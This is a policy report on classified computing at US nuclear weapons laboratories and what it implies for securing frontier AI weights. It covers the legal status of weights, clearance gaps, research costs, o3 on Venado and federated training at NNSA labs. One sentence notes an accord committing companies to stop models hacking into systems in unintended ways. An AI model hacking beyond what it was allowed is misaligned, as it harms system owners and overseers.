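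### Could the Atomic Energy Act cover an AI model?

The Act covers only information about particular nuclear subjects, no matter how valuable or dangerous other information is. A model's weights aren't Restricted Data just because the model is extremely good at hacking. But if a model can answer questions about nuclear weapons, whether its answers are Restricted Data is a separate question from whether its weights are.

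Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has combined only public sources. The output would then resemble Morland's article. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

To convict the developer of one of the serious offences, prosecutors would still need to prove that it intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe it would. Zhang and Henderson expect this to be fairly easy. In the Progressive case, Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article could cause it, and AI companies have published warnings about nuclear misuse of their own models. But Warren was deciding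 whether to delay an article, and a criminal jury would probably want much more evidence. It would also be bad for safety if a company's public warnings became evidence against it.

The Act is harder to apply to weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be born secret if anyone could extract nuclear weapons information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers that reveal such information would be born secret. Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the specific weights holding the information would be secret, but nobody can reliably find all of those weights and separate them from the rest.

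Even if a court accepted the argument, the Act would be an awkward way to protect weights. The developer's own engineers would need Q clearances to work on their model, and the company would have to move it to approved computers. Removing the nuclear knowledge from the model would also end the legal protection, although a thief would still want nearly everything left.

Congress could create a new category of secret for advanced models. It would have to decide which models to include. Several companies and countries are building similar systems, and anyone can download some of them. Congress would also face the constitutional question left open in 1979, when the government dropped its case against The Progressive magazine.

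Export controls are quicker to apply. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to some foreign nationals inside the United States can count as exporting it, so a developer may need a licence to show it to some of its own staff. The controls restrict what a company may share, but they don't help it determine whom it can trust.

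### Attempts to close the gap

A company can get clearances for employees if a government agency sponsors them for classified work, but not just because its own models are valuable. In June 2025, members of the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the technology against theft. Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee introduced a companion bill, FedScoop reported. A related provision in an intelligence bill covered model weights, insider threats and clearances, according to ClearanceJobs.

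Congress enacted a version that December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). It requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states and lets him work with companies on a voluntary basis. It doesn't mention clearances or require developers to follow the guidance.

Another section of the same defence law has more force. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the Defense Department must write security rules for the AI it buys, including the weights and source code, and put them into its contracts. A developer that wants to sell to the department would have to comply, but the rules wouldn't cover models the department doesn't buy.

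President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also took a voluntary approach. It requires the NSA's director to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before a wider release, with protections that include safeguards against insiders, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that, under its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licences or permits.

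The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, contains the offer that comes closest to filling the gap in vetting. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which could include threat intelligence, better security for data centres and help with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't explain whether officials would search government files for a company, or what an employee could do if the officials made a mistake.

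The CSIS article on the laboratories' AI partnerships proposes designating frontier developers as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. The developers would then receive some of what the laboratories' counterintelligence staff already receive, without having to make their research secret.

The White House accord of September 2026 deals mainly with a different danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams check the controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they also agreed to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An auditor hired under the accord may find weak security, but the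 company chooses the auditor, and the accord gives nobody the authorizing official's power to keep a system switched off.

At a later meeting, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Defense Department set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and many have promised to investigate technology companies. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what form any new AI policy would take.

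### The case against more secrecy

Secrecy that protects a developer's models would also hide its mistakes. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order classifies the test for covered models without requiring even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that it gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Academic researchers won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and some of the models' developers may not either if they lack clearances. She accepts that publishing the test could show adversaries what the government can't detect.

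The laboratories' history gives some support to her worry. The public knows about the weaknesses in the Los Alamos network largely because GAO could inspect the network and publish some of its findings. A private developer with the laboratories' secrecy but not their inspectors would be harder to check than private developers or the laboratories are now. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, but it doesn't attribute the halt in publishing to classification.

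Immigrant scientists would bear much of the burden of stricter vetting. Reno and Freeh denied that Lee's ethnicity had influenced his treatment, but many Asian American scientists didn't believe them. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It ended the campaign in 2022 after critics complained that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. AI companies depend on foreign-born researchers far more than weapons laboratories do. A clearance system would be meant partly to keep talent from going to competitors abroad, but one that excluded foreign-born researchers could send some of the best there.

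Officials could also use clearances as leverage. In February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. If the government had also controlled clearances for Anthropic's researchers, it could have stopped them from working on the company's own models, and judges might have been much less willing to intervene.

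These powers also did not prevent the best-known lapses at the laboratories. Wen Ho Lee held a Q clearance, and so did Jessica Quintana, who took documents home in 2006. Violations of the Atomic Energy Act carried severe penalties throughout, and the Department of Energy had been able to fine contractors for years before the Quintana case.

Defenders of the system can reply that its successes are invisible, because nobody can count the employees who considered selling a secret and decided against it, or the applicants whom investigators rightly turned away. That is a fair point, but it would be just as hard to disprove if the system deterred nobody.

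There is better evidence that the powers help after a lapse. FBI agents could search Lee's office, and prosecutors could use the threat of prison to bargain for his sworn account of the tapes. His plea agreement also required him to take a polygraph and keep answering questions for up to a year. But the tapes were still missing more than a year after the plea.

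## What classified computing costs in research time and staff

Classified computing slows research at the weapons laboratories in at least four ways. New staff wait for clearances and computer accounts, and programmers take longer to find and fix faults. Some good scientists can't work there or don't want to. A security lapse can stop work for weeks or months. The most specific evidence dates from 2000 to 2005, when the laboratories were in turmoil over the Wen Ho Lee case and the missing disks, and much of it comes from managers with grievances.

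### Waiting for a clearance

In January 2000 Douglass Post led a group of about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore. He told Daukantas that he had recently lost five workers, one of whom had waited 13 months for a clearance before leaving for the browser maker Netscape. Other recruits had waited months to start classified work, and the laboratory was also slow to issue accounts on its classified computers.

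Post didn't give an average wait, and a frustrated manager is likely to mention his worst case. He also blamed the delays on cuts in clearance funding, so secrecy wasn't their only cause. Still, the lab risked losing the programmer as well as a year's salary, because Livermore is close to Silicon Valley, where a good programmer with no classified work to do could easily find a job.

David Cooper, a senior manager in Livermore's Computation Directorate, took a milder view. He had heard complaints about a perceived lack of trust, but none about whether scientists could do their work. He told Daukantas that people who took jobs at the laboratory understood the restrictions, and that others stayed away.

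Cooper and Post may both have been right. A manager at a weapons laboratory hears few complaints that the rules make work impossible, because the people who stay are mostly those who can put up with the rules, and he doesn't hear from people who never applied.

### Who stays away and who leaves

In November 1999 Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals, although the Energy Secretary was willing to consider exceptions. Allen Hartford, who directed science and technology programmes there, said the moratorium had little effect on postdoctoral hiring, because only three of the 56 applicants in December were foreign.

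Three foreign applicants was far fewer than one might have expected, since some American physical science departments drew half of their graduate students from abroad at the time. Some potential applicants may have heard about the moratorium and not applied. Others probably already knew that it would be difficult for them to build a career at a weapons laboratory.

American scientists also objected. An employee group at Livermore collected 466 electronic signatures from weapons laboratory workers on a petition against polygraph tests. The Energy Secretary then decided that fewer tests would be enough.

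The mood at Los Alamos was much worse by August 2000, when Baker and Hamilton visited to review the loss of the two hard drives. Staff described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices, and colleagues who had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One employee said the only safe and secure way to work was to do nothing. Another said the laboratory had lost half of its computing-science people in three years because of the emphasis on punishment.

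Baker and Hamilton concluded that recent events had "devastated morale and productivity" and had already made it harder to attract and keep talented people. They didn't publish figures for resignations or lost output, and the claim about losing half the computing staff had no named source. A wildfire had also just swept through the area, and software companies were paying very well. Baker and Hamilton were describing the effects of a crisis, and a laboratory that had kept its secrets on isolated computers without a scandal might have had much happier staff.

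Losing staff can damage security as well as research. Post warned that higher turnover at Livermore would put more people who knew classified information into private companies. The laboratories can make former employees promise to keep secrets, but can no longer supervise their work.

The loss of outside collaborators is harder to count, because there is no record of the mistakes a visitor would have spotted if she had been given permission to come. Baker and Hamilton wrote that good science needs open access to information and freewheeling debate, while security requires limiting each person to what she needs to know. They thought the laboratories' scientists had to be able to work with universities and other countries to stay at the forefront of nuclear technology.

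### How much longer a code takes

Post had moved to Los Alamos by April 2004, when he gave a talk on the large weapons codes that the laboratories had been writing since 1996. His slides from the talk, *Lessons Learned from ASCI* (2004), come closest to quantifying the delay. ASCI, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, was the simulation programme's earlier name.

Post started with a rule of thumb from commercial software, which estimates the schedule in months by raising a program's number of function points to the power of 0.47. Function points are a weighted count of such things as the program's inputs, outputs and files. To adjust the estimate for the laboratories, he multiplied it by 1.6 and added up to a year and a half for recruiting people, getting them cleared and letting them learn the work.

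One Livermore code came to about 4,800 function points. The commercial rule gives a development time of roughly 4.5 years for a program that size. Multiplying by 1.6 raises that to 7.2 years, and adding a year and a half gives the 8.7 years in Post's slides. By this estimate, the laboratory needed nearly twice as long as a software company would.

Classification can't account for all of the extra 4.2 years. Post multiplied by 1.6 for several reasons, and only one was the awkwardness of working on both classified and unclassified computers. The others included unstable new supercomputers, the change to machines with thousands of processors, and the need to invent new algorithms. A team writing an unclassified climate model for the same machines would have had most of these other problems too.

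The multiplier adds about 2.7 years to the Livermore code. Classification would account for around six months of that if its share were a fifth, and well over a year if its share were half. Post didn't divide the total among its causes, so either could be true. Finding out would require two similar teams to write the same program, one under classification and one not, and Post had no such comparison.

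Badly designed rules can slow research more than isolation requires. Baker and Hamilton found that some employees couldn't run programs they needed if those programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because the employees weren't allowed to leave a classified computer running unattended. They also said that rules had often changed without anyone consulting the people who had to follow them, sometimes apparently in response to pressure from the press or Congress.

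### Forty attempts to fix a bug

Transfers between classified and unclassified computers can add up. Suppose a programmer needs 40 attempts to fix a fault, and each attempt takes two hours to change the code, run it and study the result. On an ordinary computer she would finish in 80 hours, or two working weeks.

Now suppose she edits the code on an unclassified computer but can test it only on a classified one, and each transfer takes four hours. Every attempt takes six hours instead of two, so the same repair takes 240 hours. If the laboratory has an unclassified twin of the classified machine and she can make 32 of her attempts there, those take 64 hours and the other eight take 48, for a total of 112.

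| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
| No boundary to cross | 40 × 2 | 80 |
| Four-hour transfer every time | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| Unclassified twin for 32 attempts | (32 × 2) + (8 × 6) | 112 |
| Unclassified twin for only 10 attempts | (10 × 2) + (30 × 6) | 200 |
| No twin, but a 15-minute transfer | 40 × 2.25 | 90 |

The twin saves her 128 hours only if it behaves enough like the classified machine to reproduce the fault. If she could make only ten attempts on it, the repair would still take 200 hours. This is a good reason to buy a companion machine with the same processors and software, even if it is much smaller. A proxy program, which imitates a real code without its secrets, also helps if it includes whatever is causing the fault.

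A faster transfer can help even more. Livermore's tape service takes about four hours, but files usually cross its one-way link within 15 minutes. With that link and no twin, the programmer would finish in 90 hours. But the link only carries files to the classified side, so any output an uncleared engineer needs to see still has to go through review, which could take much longer than four hours.

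The example also exaggerates the loss a little, because the programmer can do something else during a transfer. She may still need time afterward to remember what she was testing.

A second supercomputer is an expensive way to save programmers' time, but the laboratories can't easily make up that time by hiring more programmers. Post argued that a code team can't grow beyond the number of people who can coordinate their work, and that people can write software only as fast as they can think. If each member of a 20-person team met one fault like that in the example, the second machine would save 2,560 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Each member would meet many such faults over the eight years it takes to write a weapons code.

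The laboratories bought unclassified companion machines well before Livermore bought Tuolumne to go with El Capitan. When Los Alamos National Laboratory bought Blue Mountain to run weapons codes, it also bought Nirvana, an unclassified system a third as fast.

### The price of a stand-down

The most expensive interruption on record came in July 2004, when the director of Los Alamos stopped almost all work there because two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser had partly blinded a student. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and let each restart once it passed a review. Unclassified computing and office work were mostly running again by mid-August, but most work with classified disks and nuclear materials resumed between October and the following February. The last activities returned to normal in May 2005.

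Los Alamos estimated that its stand-down cost $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found that neither figure was accurate, because nobody had asked employees to record how much time they lost. The laboratory later said that calculating the actual cost would take more than 16,000 hours of staff time and cost $1.6 million.

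GAO explained the gap between the Los Alamos and NNSA estimates with a hypothetical department whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work restarted, Los Alamos would count a loss of $6,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all work had restarted. NNSA also included a share of the laboratory's overhead, such as management and administration, which Los Alamos mostly left out.

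| Cost, in millions of dollars | Los Alamos estimate | NNSA upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Labour in support departments while they were stopped | 23 | Included below |
| Share of the laboratory's support costs | 0 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

The laboratory's own method would have given about $155 million if it had included the missing support costs. The real cost was probably between that and $370 million, though neither estimate included the cost of later delays or of fixing more than 3,000 less urgent problems that the reviews found. Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run, so even its own low estimate was 6 per cent of a year's spending.

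The effect on simulation was smaller than the headline figures suggest. The supercomputers stayed on throughout, and scientists at Livermore and elsewhere could still use them, but Los Alamos's own scientists couldn't do classified computing until mid-September. They missed three of that year's 13 project milestones and completed them two to six months after the fiscal year ended. To catch up, they worked overtime and removed the spare time from later schedules. The head of simulation said this put longer-term work at risk, including a method for measuring how uncertain the codes' predictions are.

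Other sites also had to wait for Los Alamos. The Pantex weapons plant needed information stored on classified disks to analyse the hazards of working on two weapons, and lost about three months on one and six on the other. Livermore was due to take over monitoring one warhead's detonators but couldn't get the parts or the disks of past data, which probably set the work back a year. The Energy Department ordered every site with such disks to stop using them until the site had counted them. Sites other than Los Alamos put the cost at $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore, though most gave estimates.

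Los Alamos used some of the time to cut its stock of classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000 and move them into 20 central libraries. The simulation staff also finished an overdue review of software quality. Managers at the laboratory and NNSA told GAO that almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. They had some interest in saying so, but Navy officials, who were waiting for refurbished warheads, also expected the laboratory to meet its main deadlines.

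Classified computing was only partly responsible for the lost time. Los Alamos had been having serious accidents for more than a year, including two in which workers were nearly killed, and NNSA's local manager had already suggested smaller safety stand-downs. The director might well have stopped some of the dangerous work even if the laboratory had no secrets, but he would have had little reason to keep scientists away from their computers for two months. An isolated AI company could also have to decide whether to stop work if it couldn't account for a drive that might hold its model, and it would still be paying for a very expensive cluster during a shutdown.

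### Delays with other causes

The laboratories' record also gives reasons to doubt that isolation is the main thing slowing them down. Post and a colleague, Richard Kendall, compared six weapons-code projects that began with similar goals. In *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm*, Post and Votta (2005) reported that about a third succeeded on time, another third succeeded late, and work on the rest stopped. They considered this typical of large software projects, and expected most other new simulation projects in science to do worse because their teams had less experience and money.

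They found that teams often missed milestones because their goals and schedules were too ambitious and they had too little support. According to Post's slides, managers had asked for eight years of work in three and a half, then changed the requirements six months before the deadline. Los Alamos had also spent more than half its code-development resources on a project that also tried to do original computer science research. That project failed and cost about $100 million.

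Post was a code developer defending code developers, so he may have been too ready to blame management. More importantly here, all six teams wrote weapons codes under much the same secrecy, so secrecy can't easily explain why some succeeded and others failed. It could still have slowed them all down.

The laboratories' publicity isn't a reliable source on these delays. While planning its next supercomputer, Los Alamos National Laboratory claimed that its researchers had met or exceeded every milestone for the new codes, but Post listed three of the four Los Alamos projects as having missed their first milestone. The laboratory may have been counting different milestones, but it was also arguing for a machine ten times as fast as Blue Mountain.

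Even so, four of the six projects had reached their goals by 2004, after managers made the schedules more realistic. The laboratories have since continued to write codes and install some of the world's fastest computers. Isolation hasn't stopped them from doing work that other scientists admire, though nobody knows what the same people would have done without it.

Some of today's delays come from the chip market and would also affect an unclassified physics laboratory. Simulating a nuclear weapon requires double-precision arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors small over a very long calculation. AI programs gain much less from it, and manufacturers increasingly design their chips for AI. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* quotes Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, calling the future "a bit stressful". Sandia has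 been testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup, to have another supplier if the big companies lose interest.

Slow purchasing is another cause. In June 2026, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, warned Amazon's conference about buying cycles of five to seven years. He said his agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. FedScoop reported that he compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. An agency that builds its own separate systems drifts towards the bank, and by the time it finishes a project, industry has moved on.

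Williams was speaking at an Amazon event on the day NNSA announced its classified cloud with Amazon, so he had an incentive to praise commercial cloud services, but his timescale is still useful for comparison. Even a 13-month wait for a clearance is much shorter than a five-year wait for a computer, and the agency could shorten the wait for computers without connecting anything to the internet. The new cloud is meant to do that for secret weapons data, but it won't help recruits who are still waiting for clearance.

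## AI models already running and training on classified machines

The weapons laboratories already run one of OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, and they have adapted other companies' models to their own data. Running a finished model does not change its weights, even if a user gives it a secret document. Adapting a model means training it further on new data, which changes the weights and may leave traces of the data in them. Frontier developers also train models from random weights, which takes far more data and computing, but neither of the laboratories' projects did this.

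### OpenAI's weights in a briefcase

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases accompanied by armed guards. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and wrote the article that April. Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI but says its reporting is independent.

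On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Vox dates the move to August. The weights were carried by hand, so nobody had to open a network route between OpenAI and the machine.

Researchers from all three weapons laboratories can use the model by typing questions at their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Officials wouldn't let Keating try it, but Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told him that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes an earlier chatbot, run in the laboratory's own section of Microsoft's cloud, that Sandia's staff used for sensitive unclassified questions.

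Los Alamos says Venado's new work includes studying how plutonium ages and checking protections against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, NNSA's acting administrator, described broader uses of AI, such as analysing diagnostic data and planning experiments (NNSA, 2025). Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help find a high explosive that wouldn't react if dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. These statements mostly describe what the laboratory hopes to do, and they don't include a weapons result from o3.

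The laboratory's announcement describes running o3 but not training it, although Vox calls the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests "training data" for AI. A scientist can give a model an old test report without changing the model's weights. The model may not have access to some of the data, because Grider showed Keating a robotic tape library holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory doesn't keep it on an accessible network.

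Neither Vox nor the announcements explain how newer versions of the model reach Venado. OpenAI could send more briefcases, or laboratory staff could use the upward transfer routes they use for other software. Until someone brings a replacement, o3 stays as it was on delivery, while internet users can use OpenAI's latest release. The agreement left the choice of model open. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model", and o3 arrived four months later.

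OpenAI also has to trust Los Alamos with a very valuable file. It said that it would review nuclear security uses selectively and that its researchers with clearances would advise on safety. It kept more direct control in a later agreement with the Pentagon. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that OpenAI provides the Pentagon with its models only through the cloud, manages the safety filters itself and can update them.

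Scientists had been using Venado for unclassified research. Vox reports that moving it to the classified network cut off a number of ongoing projects.

### Three laboratories train one model

Commercial models often answer weapons scientists' questions poorly because their developers never had the laboratories' data. One remedy is to search for documents relevant to each question and give them to the model. But Carlson (2026) points out in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the laboratories can't easily share those documents even with each other. Sandia therefore led a project in federated learning, a method in which several sites train one model together without pooling their data.

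The laboratories had a prototype by December 2025. They named it Chandler, after an Arizona city that they treat as a symbolic midpoint between the three sites, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. The team started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and later added a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia. Anyone can download these models, so the laboratories didn't have to protect a company's secrets.

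Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Staff at each laboratory put their data into a format that the training software can read.
2. A server at Sandia sends the same copy of the model to all three laboratories.
3. At each laboratory, a program called a client submits a job to the local supercomputer, which trains the copy on local data.
4. The clients send their changed weights back to the server through encrypted connections.
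5. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.20, and the three laboratories return 0.23, 0.19 and 0.27. The server averages these to 0.23, and every laboratory starts the next round with that value. The server does this for each of the model's billions of weights. Nvidia's NVFlare software coordinates the rounds, and Meta's Torchtitan does most of the training.

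The team first tested the method on public scientific papers from the arXiv website, all newer than the data that Meta had used for Llama 3. The papers came to about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which the team split evenly between the laboratories. For comparison, it also trained models on all the papers in one place and on Sandia's third alone. Carlson reports the times in hours, with eight rounds for each federated run:

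| Model size | Processors | All papers in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion weights | 4 AMD MI300A | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 billion weights | 4 Nvidia H100 | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 70 billion weights | 64 AMD MI300A | 38 | 12 | Unfinished |

The federated runs finished sooner than the single-site runs on the full set of papers because three laboratories were working at once. They still took much longer than Sandia's run on its own third of the papers. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting in the supercomputers' queues, which Carlson's figures can include. The three sites also have to stay synchronized, which he identifies as a source of failures in large runs.

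Memory was an early obstacle, because the server has to hold several copies of the model while it averages them. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. That looks like a mistake, since 70 billion 32-bit numbers take 280 gigabytes, and 130 is close to the size in 16-bit precision. Sending a 130-gigabyte copy between laboratories would take about 11 minutes at the 200 megabytes per second that Sandia's users reached over the classified links by 2005.

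The laboratories solved the memory problem with help from Nvidia, Argonne National Laboratory and Flower, which makes similar software. Outside programmers could help because the test used public papers and open models. The training software, Torchtitan, was harder to manage. It was changing so fast that the team had difficulty keeping a working version, and jobs on the AMD processors often stalled until they timed out. A team on a classified network would have to bring in each corrected version through an upward transfer.

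### What ran on El Capitan

Sandia Lab News reported that Torchtitan scaled well on both AMD and Nvidia processors, "including results on Livermore's El Capitan". *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that training of the 8-billion-weight model sped up almost in proportion to the number of nodes, from one to 32. At the larger sizes, the AMD processors matched or slightly beat Nvidia's.

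Carlson's chart of what appears to be the same test labels the AMD machine El Dorado, a smaller system with the same kind of processor as El Capitan. The published curve is therefore better evidence about the processors and software than about El Capitan itself. El Capitan has thousands of nodes, and a program that runs well on 32 nodes can slow down or fail when it has to coordinate thousands.

Sandia Lab News quoted Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, as saying that the agency was "going to need" a way to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. It didn't claim that the prototype had learned from classified data. By September 2026, according to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories had deployed the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, and then used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three sites.

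The models the laboratories trained probably learned from at least some classified data, since an appendix to the paper says nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce "the classified portion" of the work. The paper doesn't say so directly, and neither the word "proprietary" nor the use of a classified machine proves it, because proprietary data can be unclassified and a classified machine can process unclassified files. The paper also doesn't give the models' size.

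There was little laboratory data at first, and the three laboratories contributed unequal amounts. Sandia's initial set had about 150 million tokens, roughly a fifth of its share of the public papers. Neither Carlson nor Kotevska and colleagues publish test scores comparing the federated model with one trained in a single place, so outsiders can see how fast the method runs but not how much the model gained.

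Kotevska and colleagues also describe a separate project that gives better evidence on quality. It adapted a 7-billion-weight model to public chemistry data on four of the Department of Energy's open-science supercomputers, giving each site different kinds of problem. After eight rounds, the shared model's average error, measured as test loss, had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model did better than any site's own model. This supports the idea that averaging can combine knowledge from different sites. Weapons data could still be harder to learn from, because there is less of it.

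### Whether the weights become Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson suggested that the weights of a model trained on public sources might count as Restricted Data if someone could extract nuclear weapons information from them. The argument is stronger for a model deliberately trained on classified documents.

Kotevska and colleagues warn that even when each site keeps its own documents, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates that sites exchange, or work out whether a particular record was in the training set. According to Sandia Lab News, research will continue into ensuring that the model doesn't memorise or repeat the shared data.

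A memorandum of understanding between the heads of the simulation programme at the three laboratories allows the laboratories to exchange model weights. It covers how they manage data and the protocols for transferring the weights. Sandia Lab News doesn't say whether the memorandum also specifies the weights' classification.

In day-to-day work, the laboratories can avoid the legal question by protecting the weights at the same level as the data they were trained on. Every machine that receives the weights must then be approved for that level. The question needs an answer only when a scientist wants to move the weights to a less protected system. A derivative classifier would normally decide, but can only apply existing guides. Questions about new kinds of nuclear information normally go to the Department of Energy's classification office, which writes the rules for Restricted Data.

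The weights also make it harder to control access to information inside the classified network. A laboratory can restrict a file to one project's staff, but if a shared model learns the file's contents in training, someone at another laboratory might get them by asking the right question. Administrators can limit who uses the model, but they can't restrict access to a single fact inside it.

Testers could question the model for weeks without it revealing any secrets, but it may still contain some, because they may have asked the wrong questions. Kotevska and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated a way to measure leakage from shared weights on large systems like these.

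Differential privacy adds random noise during training to set a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and researchers have tested improved versions of the technique only in controlled settings. It works best for secrets that appear in a single record, such as one patient's diagnosis. A weapon's dimensions may appear in hundreds of reports, and hiding the influence of any one report wouldn't hide the dimensions.

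### Mission, Vision and the Pentagon's plan

Los Alamos plans to install two more AI-capable supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission is for national security work and Vision is for open science, so Vision should replace some of what researchers lost when Venado moved. Vox expected both to start operating in the summer of 2026. That July, NNSA (2026) gave a later schedule, in which only a first test server would arrive that summer and full deployment would follow in 2027 and 2028.

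Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both machines around Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. NNSA says these will support simulation as well as AI. Reuters reported in May 2026 that some scientists are worried about simulation performance, because by some measures Rubin chips are slower than their predecessors at double-precision arithmetic. Nvidia replied that it is still committed to scientific computing and wants a balanced chip that can handle both simulation and AI.

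In March 2026 MIT Technology Review quoted a defence official as saying that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the companies' models would be copied into a data centre approved for classified projects. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to see it. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would first test the models on unclassified data.

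Until then, the Pentagon had let companies' models process its classified data but not train on it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* repeats the original report's warning that training could embed sensitive intelligence, such as surveillance reports, in the models. The military would then have the same problem as the laboratories, but with more users and more kinds of secrets. The March reports described a plan still under discussion.

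Such a plan would also separate the company's commercial model from its military copy. OpenAI or a competitor could send weights into the classified data centre, but it would be very hard to get the adapted weights cleared for release. The company might learn which training methods worked, but the classified data would not improve its commercial model.

### More ways in

CSIS warns that partnerships with AI companies give attackers more targets. It is mainly concerned about the unclassified computing around the weapons programme, such as data staging areas and shared cloud tools. If a laboratory's defences are strong, an attacker can try a company or university that holds some of the same data. Chinese state-linked hackers have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach sensitive data elsewhere.

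CSIS also warns that a spy who wanted only a company's AI secrets might break into a system shared with nuclear research. US officials could mistake this for preparation to attack the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully than they would to the theft of company secrets. CSIS notes that fear of such a response might deter some attackers, but relying on that would be risky.

The delivery of o3 avoided some of these risks because no cable connected OpenAI's offices to Venado. But if someone had tampered with the model at OpenAI, the guards would have delivered the altered version. A matching checksum would not have revealed the tampering, just as the valid signature on the SolarWinds update did not reveal the malicious code inside it.

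The laboratories accept these risks partly because they can't build comparable models themselves. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, argued in its January 2025 announcement that threats to the country were becoming more complex and needed new approaches (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). He later said the partnership would help the United States keep its competitive advantage in AI.

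They also hope to save time on particular jobs. Ahrens and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a model extended with classified weapons data could help staff find the cause of a defect in an ageing warhead. They reported that AI approximations of some simulations ran up to 1,000 times faster with limited loss of accuracy, which would let designers explore options that had required too much computation. But they wanted people to stay involved in high-consequence decisions, or AI to be limited to solutions that staff had validated, until the laboratories could better judge when to trust a model.

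## How far the precedent carries over to frontier AI training

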